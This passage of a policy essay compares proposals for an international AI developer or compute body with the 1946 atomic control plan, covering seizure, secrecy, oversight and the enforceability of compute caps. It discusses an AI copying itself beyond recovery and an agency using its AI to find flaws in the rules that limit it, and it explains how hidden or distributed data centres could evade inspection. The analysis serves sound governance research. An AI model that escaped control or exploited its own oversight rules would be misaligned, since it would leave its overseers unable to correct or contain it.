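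Suppose MAGIC has worked for five years at a single site in Singapore, the paper's own example, and the host government then seizes the site. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss this case. The government would gain the chips, the weights of the world's most advanced models and the research records. There is no equivalent of denaturing, because a model that MAGIC uses every day already works. If some of the staff cooperated, or the government had its own engineers, it could be using the system within days.

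The other members have no equivalent laboratory because their own moratorium forbids one. They still have chips, since MAGIC would limit how companies use their hardware but would not take it away. At full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MAGIC's limit, in about twelve days. But the other members lack knowledge, because MAGIC's scientists work in separate groups and a French or Chinese researcher who returns home can describe only part of what the consortium learned.

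Two of MAGIC's safeguards would make it worse if a government seized the site. Its sensitive computers have no connection to outside networks, which keeps thieves out but also makes it difficult for members to shut the machines down from abroad. MAGIC is also supposed to build AI that people can reliably control, so if it succeeds, the system will probably obey the government that seizes it. An uncontrollable system would be less useful to that government, though more dangerous to everyone.

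Singapore could not hold out for long against a blockade, and its government would know that. A great power that took the laboratory by sending in troops or pressuring the host would have an army to defend it.

In Forethought's version, the United States is the country most likely to attempt a seizure. If it seized its half of the computers while a model was running and managed to copy the weights, the eight allies would still have the other half. They could also unlock the stored weights without American consent, because any six of the nine founders are enough. Both sides would then have the model and roughly equal computing power, which is close to what the consultants wanted. But the eight would have to act together immediately, and most of the engineers would probably work for an American company under contract to the project.

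Forethought also proposes that the rules governing the AI's character prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, a protection that had no counterpart in 1946. A seized plant will separate uranium for anyone who can operate it, whereas a model trained in this way might refuse to help a government that had broken the treaty. However, a government with the weights, chips and engineers would try to retrain it. The draft treaty requires models that nobody can realistically modify to make unsafe, but it doesn't specify how to build them.

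The compute organisation relies on its members' ability to disable or destroy the shared system. A minority of members, perhaps around 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. With 20 members, six would be enough, so the host could not prevent this by winning over a majority. If the host had disabled the switches, a state with long-range missiles could strike the site. This would probably stop the aggressor, but it could also leave every member without the shared system, whereas the 1946 plan would have left the other states with their plants.

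Under Plan A, countries would host data centres owned by other countries. If Canada seized Chinese data centres on its territory, China could order the chips to stop, provided that the shutdown software still worked. Canada would then be unable to run the chips but could still use them as leverage. Friedman calls such data centres "valuable economic hostages" and contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, which allow their owners to wait for better information.

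### Secrecy about the technology and secrecy about the agency

The Authority would have had secrets too. The United States planned to keep the design of the bomb to itself until the last stage of the handover. But the consultants insisted that the nations of the world be "thoroughly informed at all times" about the Authority's operations, even when those nations did not know how to do the work themselves.

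MAGIC makes less of this distinction. Hausenloy and colleagues complain that today's AI companies work behind closed doors and know far more than the governments affected by them. Yet MAGIC's members would receive only vetted results, from scientists bound to secrecy. Suppose a member government hears that MAGIC has begun training a much more capable model without proving the last one safe. A scientist from that country may work in another group and know nothing about it. If she does know, the paper offers her no lawful way to tell anyone.

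Brundage handles secrecy better. He wants the weights of advanced models kept secret, but argues that hiding a project does not make it secure, because outsiders can find weaknesses in a security system only if they know how it works. Other countries would also see a hidden project as an attempt to race ahead, and might speed up in response. He therefore proposes strong protection for whistleblowers and clear rules on who may see information and who may change an AI's goals. If the leaders make a false claim, well-informed staff should be able to disprove it quickly.

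His plan to keep teams from learning one another's research secrets works against this, since an engineer who sees only one part of the training process may not recognise a false claim about another. If the barriers reduced outsiders' trust in the project too much, he would drop them and rely on the project's lead in computing power.

The coalition's Lab would publish most of its code, and an operator would have to prove that its servers were running the published version. This check is useful because users can't tell from public code alone what a server is running. But the Lab would also screen its staff more strictly than the most sensitive nuclear and biological laboratories do, and member states would pass laws against leaks.

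Plan A goes furthest in the other direction by making all AI research public. Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes this as the strangest and most important part of the plan, because developers who cannot keep discoveries to themselves have less reason to race for them. According to Astral Codex Ten, data centres that train AI would also record basic facts, such as the size of each run, in a public database and show that they run the code they claim to run.

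Outside research also had a practical use in the 1946 design, because the Authority's engineers would have met other people's ideas whenever they reviewed a reactor design or visited a licensed laboratory. MAGIC would have fewer such contacts. Universities and companies would still work on narrow and smaller models, and some might find a way to get more ability from less computation. If MAGIC's isolated staff missed the discovery, the people responsible for its cap on computation would not know that the cap was now too high.

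The MAGIC paper proposes an optional "compute bank" that would let outsiders use the consortium's chips under supervision. This resembles the Authority's arrangement for research reactors, in which a university could use the nuclear material while the Authority kept the right to inspect. The compute bank is the part of the paper closest to the consultants' view of outside science, though it appears only in a footnote.

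### Owning the material or limiting its use

Ownership would have helped the Authority detect violations, because anyone else's uranium mine would have been illegal, whatever the ore was for. MAGIC would ban certain uses of chips but leave the chips with their owners. A company could lawfully run a data centre with 100,000 chips, which at full speed would reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. One run past the limit would not be a catastrophe, since GPT-4 went well past it, but the computers, the building and the electricity bill would look the same before and after the violation. Lawful and unlawful operators would therefore be hard to tell apart, which is much the same reason the 1946 consultants rejected a treaty against the bomb.

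Plan A also leaves chips in private hands, but it makes violations easier to detect. Owners need permission to resell chips, and an unregistered large data centre is a violation even if it is used only for weather forecasting. In this respect Plan A is closer than MAGIC to the 1946 ban on unauthorised mining, even though Plan A has no international laboratory.

The compute organisation comes closest to the Authority's control of nuclear material. It would track new chips from the factory to its own sites. Later it would let states control a growing share for approved uses, under a quota that took account of population and need. The proposal focuses on control more than ownership, and Baruch's version of the atomic plan was similarly flexible about ownership. Physical control might matter more than legal title, although the present owners would want to know whether they would be paid.

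Compensating owners is a larger problem than it was in 1946. Uranium had few other uses then, yet the consultants left compensation to later negotiators. Advanced chips are among the most valuable assets of some of the world's richest companies, which is probably one reason most AI plans license or cap the use of chips instead of taking them over. Brundage suggests that companies could share a secure data centre, with its guards and power supply, while each keeps ownership of its chips inside.

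Forethought's joint project would instead own its finished models and sell remote access to some of them. Customers would send questions and receive answers, but would never have the weights. This is safer in one respect than the Authority's leases, under which reactor fuel left the agency's possession and a government could drive off the inspectors and keep it. The project could cut off a government's access to a model if it tried to misuse it.

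Brundage's plan to distribute weaker copies is more like leasing fuel. A country would get a model less capable than the best one, perhaps in a secure data centre built for the purpose. He acknowledges that recipients might train such a model further and make it more harmful, just as a state might have tried to reverse the denaturing of its fuel. The consultants at least had an estimate of how long reversing the denaturing would take, though it was too optimistic.

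### Overseers and the order of the handover

Besides oversight by a United Nations organ, the consultants hoped governments would stay in close touch with the Authority through its international staff and the daily work of licensing reactors. These arrangements were limited, but they kept the overseers separate from the people who ran the plants.

None of the five plans for a joint body gives this job to the United Nations. Forethought's plan would give a seat on a board of governors to every country with more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders would qualify with just under 2% each. India would receive a share of the profits without investing, so it would have no seat unless it bought one. Such a board protects the investors but gives little protection to countries that might be harmed by a decision that benefits all the investors.

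Hausenloy and colleagues say a scientific observatory or an auditing body could work alongside MAGIC, but they do not give either authority over it. The coalition's Lab would also have a conflict of interest, because it would earn part of its income by issuing certificates of compliance and could end up selling approval to its competitors. A separate agency with its own budget would be better suited to issuing the certificates.

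The compute organisation has the most developed oversight of the six. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. A large enough minority of members could halt progress in AI even if the leaders wanted to continue. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences. These rules govern what the agency itself may do with the technology, an issue the consultants hardly raised. If the Authority had built bombs for research, they could not have helped it win an argument with its overseers. An organisation with the best AI, however, might use it to write more persuasive reports or to find flaws in the rules that limit it.

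Brundage also asks how members could gracefully wind the project down if it became ineffective or corrupt, a question the other plans mostly leave alone. The consultants' answer was again the strategic balance. The members of an AI project with one site would have to decide who kept the computers and who got a copy of the weights. They would agree more easily beforehand, while none of them knew which model would matter.

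Brundage and the consultants both put the most dangerous step late, after the institution has had time to prove itself. For the Authority this step was research on explosives, and for Brundage it is the push far beyond human intelligence. He also wants the members to benefit along the way from commercial spin-offs and published science, so that governments do not pay for years before they get anything.

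Hausenloy and colleagues start with national bans, so the main sacrifice would come first. They expect MAGIC to begin its research with models about as strong as GPT-4, but do not say whether OpenAI would have to hand over its weights or MAGIC would train its own model. A handover was the most contentious part of the 1946 plan, and a company's shareholders would be at least as hard to deal with as the US Congress.

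Forethought makes its whole treaty provisional. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the creation of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This avoids locking in rules that nobody can yet assess. It also means the United States would negotiate the permanent terms after it had AGI on its territory and needed its allies less.

### Citing the plan and resembling it

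Four features would have made the Authority more than an inspectorate. It would have had the sole right to do dangerous nuclear work, done that work itself, and held the nuclear material, and it could have treated any unauthorised operation as a violation, whatever its purpose.

The compute organisation would have all four. MAGIC would have all but control of the material. Forethought's project would have most of them in a weaker form, because it could let others do large runs, would hire companies to do its own work, and would own the models but not all the chips. None of the three relies on the 1946 plan.

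The coalition's Lab, whose proposal cites that plan as its best inspiration, clearly has only one of the four, because it would build AI itself but leave its partners free to do the same. Brundage's project also starts with one and might acquire others. The two joint developers whose proposals mention Baruch by name are therefore the least like the Authority, while the proposals for the three most like it don't mention him.

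Comparing the proposals on other features would give a different order. The Lab would be open to every state on the same terms, much as the Authority was meant to serve the whole world, whereas Forethought's project would begin with nine countries and an American majority. Brundage's openness about the project itself is closer to the consultants' outlook than MAGIC's secrecy is. Six proposals are too few to show that those citing the plan generally depart from it, but they do show that citing the plan is a poor guide to how closely a proposal follows it.

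One explanation is that the name and the design serve different purposes. Guerreschi uses Baruch's name to show that a government once proposed something equally ambitious. The details of the 1946 plan do not matter for that purpose, so he could keep the name when his campaign turned from a laboratory to a treaty led by the United States and China. An author who wants to stop a race among developers has to work out who may train a model and who holds the chips, and can arrive at much the same design as the 1946 plan without any interest in it.

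The compute organisation's design may derive from its model, the European Coal and Steel Community. France proposed the Community in May 1950, only a few years after its members had fought one another, and its common market was working by 1953. But the Community's founders did not need to control all the world's coal and steel, and any member that left would have kept its own mines and mills. A member leaving an AI organisation with one or two sites could not separate its share so easily.

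In 1946 the consultants expected other states to have a year's warning after a seizure, because the material itself took a long time to turn into weapons. None of the six AI proposals, including those that name Baruch, gives anything like that much warning, and a better charter could not provide it.

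## Whether computing power can be controlled as uranium was to be

The 1946 consultants could promise a year's warning because of the physical properties of uranium and plutonium. Their plan relied on four claims: the raw material was scarce, nobody could turn it into bombs unnoticed, experts could separate dangerous work from safe work, and a government that seized a plant would need a long time to make weapons. A plan to cap training compute needs chips to have similar properties.

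### What it takes to break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also the legal limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that much computation, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times. According to Scher and colleagues, two models that anyone can download were much closer to the limit, with DeepSeek-R1 at about four times and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about five.

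Analysts usually count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If each therefore does only 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cap of 10²⁴ operations equals 2.5 billion seconds of work by one chip. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days, and a hundred in about 290 days. If the chips worked half as efficiently, each run would take twice as long, so a thousand chips would still finish in about two months.

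A training run the size of Grok 4's is much harder. At the same speed, it would take 500,000 chips for 29 days, or about 40,000 for a year. A small organisation could therefore exceed the cap, but only a large one could match the most advanced models of 2025 using that year's methods.

### A scarce input

The 1946 plan depended on uranium being much harder to find in useful quantities than clay or iron. Chips consist largely of silicon, one of the main elements in clay, but the ability to manufacture them is scarce.

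The ability to make AI chips is very concentrated. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that the chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Belfield compares this with the nuclear industry, where each type of equipment on the international list of nuclear dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

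*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, they could stop production, because few factories make the chips. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present. In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, since new uranium deposits can be found in remote places.

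The strongest objection concerns the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Breaking the cap in a month would take a thousand of them, or about one in 20,000. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

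An inspector may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Governments could find more, since they can demand sales records and search buildings. But even if they found 98.5% of the 20.2 million chips, as the AI Futures Project hopes, about 300,000 would still be missing. Together, those could perform 3×10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, fifteen times the compute used to train GPT-4.

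Some governments may not want to help locate chips. Peter Barnett of MIRI warns in *The Closing Window* that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect, or refuse to let inspectors count those in its military data centres. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace because they leave few records.

Something similar happened to the atomic plan. In 1950 Acheson, by then secretary of state, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission whether the technical basis of international control still held. Its acting chairman, Sumner Pike, replied that nobody had discovered a way to release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium or thorium. But by then the United States had accumulated large stocks of uranium 235 and plutonium, and the Soviet Union had made atomic weapons. Pike thought both changes created serious problems for starting the system. The consultants had been right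 about the ore, but controlling the mines was less useful once so much of it had already been mined.

### Activity that is hard to hide

The consultants accepted that a state might hide one mine, but not that it could hide a whole bomb programme. A frontier data centre is also hard to hide, but breaking a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP does not require one. The times in this table assume the same chip speed as before, and the other details come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

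| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, often with rows of cooling towers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days |

Cooling equipment makes the largest of these sites easier to detect. Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10-megawatt limit is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

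Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. There are several hundred known data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues for three years, the work of 10,000 H100s will need about 2.4 megawatts, well below the level at which the satellite test succeeded.

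A government that tried to hide its machines could conceal more. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply, so a state might power them without the public grid. It could also divide the training among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the growing success of this method as a challenge for inspectors. Underwater data centres would also be hard for them to find.

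Inspectors would have other sources, such as informants and the companies that supply specialised data centre equipment. They could borrow a practice from the IAEA and check the plans of declared buildings for rooms that might hold undeclared machines. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so somebody might notice if a government recruited many of them. A small secret site is also less of a threat if it can only train models like those already in use. The training runs that frighten governments most are still the largest, which are also the easiest to detect.

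That suggests setting the limit higher, as some proposals do. Of the four plans with a strict cap that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, is one of the two at 10²⁷, though they had started from 10²⁴ two years earlier. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a million H100s for 29 days or about 80,000 for a year, which would be very hard to hide. But a cap at that level would let every company train a model with twice the computation of Grok 4. Raising the cap makes it easier to enforce but permits more powerful models, and nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires.

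### A line between dangerous and safe

The consultants relied on denaturing to make much of the atomic industry safe, but confidence in it soon weakened. In April 1946 twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a statement that now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They thought building a plant to remove the denaturing substance and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A state that already had such a plant might need only months. In some cases the denatured material would still explode, though much less powerfully.

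A compute cap sets a limit that is easier to state but goes out of date faster, because the same ability takes less computation each year. Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold reduction a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers the rate from models' test scores, release dates and training compute. Its central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year, with a range from one (no progress) to fifty. For the models with the most efficient methods, its central estimate is ninefold. Barnett cites figures from three to sixty.

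The differences matter because the reductions multiply. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. This is what an equally capable one would take in three years:

| Yearly reduction | Computation needed after three years | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 |
| Twofold | 1.3×10²³ FLOP | 125 |
| Threefold | 3.7×10²² FLOP | 37 |
| Sixfold | 4.6×10²¹ FLOP | 5 |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6×10¹⁸ FLOP | 1, for about three hours |

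With a threefold reduction, a university department could train the model, and with a sixfold one, a single server might be enough. The last row extrapolates from the highest estimate and is not a forecast, but it shows that no one can promise much about a fixed cap.

There is good reason to doubt that progress reaches small machines so quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retested older and newer training methods at different scales. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. At a very small scale, 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new results suggest that the gain could be only twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. At 2023 levels of computation, most of the measured gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

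Someone who trains on a few chips may therefore benefit less from new methods than a company with a large data centre. But even the 37-chip run in the table is more than three million times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so this result doesn't show that such a run is impossible. The result also suggests that progress comes in jumps, so a treaty could hold for years and then fail soon after somebody invented a successor to the transformer.

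Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways:

- They can let the model compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training total.
- They can train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.
- They can fine-tune an existing model on new material, typically for less than 1% of the original computation.

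For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% of the training compute is 10²² FLOP, which ten chips can perform in 29 days. The MIRI draft tries to address this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training, but that would still allow ten such attempts. The limit also does not cover a model that becomes more capable by using more computation to answer each question.

MIRI's draft would restrict research that weakens the cap and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. At the assumed speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone using an unmonitored cluster could not do much today. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 67 days after three years. If it became six times as efficient each year, they would need about eight days. The rule would delay such training, but the length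 of the delay depends on whether the research restrictions work.

Barnett suggests that inspectors regularly interview AI researchers about their work. This might help monitor research done by people, but a state could keep its own programme secret, and interviews would be of little use once AI systems could do the research. An exclusive AI developer could keep up by doing its own research, as the Authority would have done. But some of its discoveries would be training methods that could be used to evade its own cap, and these would be easier to steal than a uranium separation plant.

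### Delay between seizure and use

A state that seized one of the Authority's plants would still have had about a year's work to do, whereas a seized AI model is already finished. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send them in a little over two hours.

Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Training may occupy 10,000 or 100,000 chips for months, because the model has to process an enormous amount of text. To answer a question, the trained model only has to process that question. According to Barnett, a few chips in a single cluster can do this. None of the detection methods in the previous table would find those chips, since even a hundred fit inside a container.

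*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The United States could hand these over on different schedules because a rival with only the knowledge would still need years to build the plants. Model weights combine the two, since they can be sent as easily as a formula and give whoever receives them the product of a data centre without having to build it.

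Copying also prevents the kind of accounting that nuclear control depends on. A tonne of uranium can be in only one place, but an inspector who finds a model's weights in the right place learns nothing about how many copies exist. A government also can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Training puts copies on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. Barnett notes that a developer with physical access to its hardware might extract the weights even if tamper-proof logs recorded the training, and he calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

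An AI that could copy itself would be even harder to recover. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

The best reply is that how much someone can do with a model depends on how many chips they have. A thief with eight chips can run only a few copies, while a government that wanted millions of AI workers, or wanted a model to think for a very long time about each problem, would need a large data centre. Inspectors monitoring the large sites could still stop such large-scale use. They might also slow theft by requiring slow outside connections, as Plan A would.

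This reply is persuasive for a danger that grows with the number of copies, such as the automation of an army. It is weaker for a model that can design a biological weapon, because one correct answer may be enough, or one that can do AI research well enough to find a method that needs even fewer chips. A slow connection also won't stop a host government that controls the building. Barnett therefore wants states to prevent anyone from training such a model, since controlling its use afterwards may be prohibitively difficult. That conclusion is reasonable for an inspectorate or a halt, but an exclusive developer exists to train the most capable models, and if it succeeds, those models will be the hardest to control.

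### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed the wider debate about AI and nuclear governance in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, followed up the references, and kept 43 works that drew on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. They fall into four groups, on the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

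Several of these works treat chips as the equivalent of uranium or other nuclear material. Hatz reports that supporters of the comparison acknowledge two limits: chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel. In one of the 43, the researcher Mauricio Baker is more hopeful, arguing that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear ones if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time.

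Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, and cautionary examples of arrangements that failed, such as a plan that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

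Her selection partly explains this result. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and those that made no explicit recommendations for AI. An author who thought nuclear history held no lessons for AI would probably not have qualified. The review shows how researchers use the comparison, but it does not test whether the policies they derive from it would work.

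In a 2024 work that Hatz reviews, Emery-Xu and colleagues name the 1946 plan and revive the consultants' idea of international control. They argue that new technologies may need solutions of similar scope, even if these limit national sovereignty. But the arrangement Hatz describes from their work, "NPT+", adapts the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not create a single developer. It would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a duty to share the benefits.
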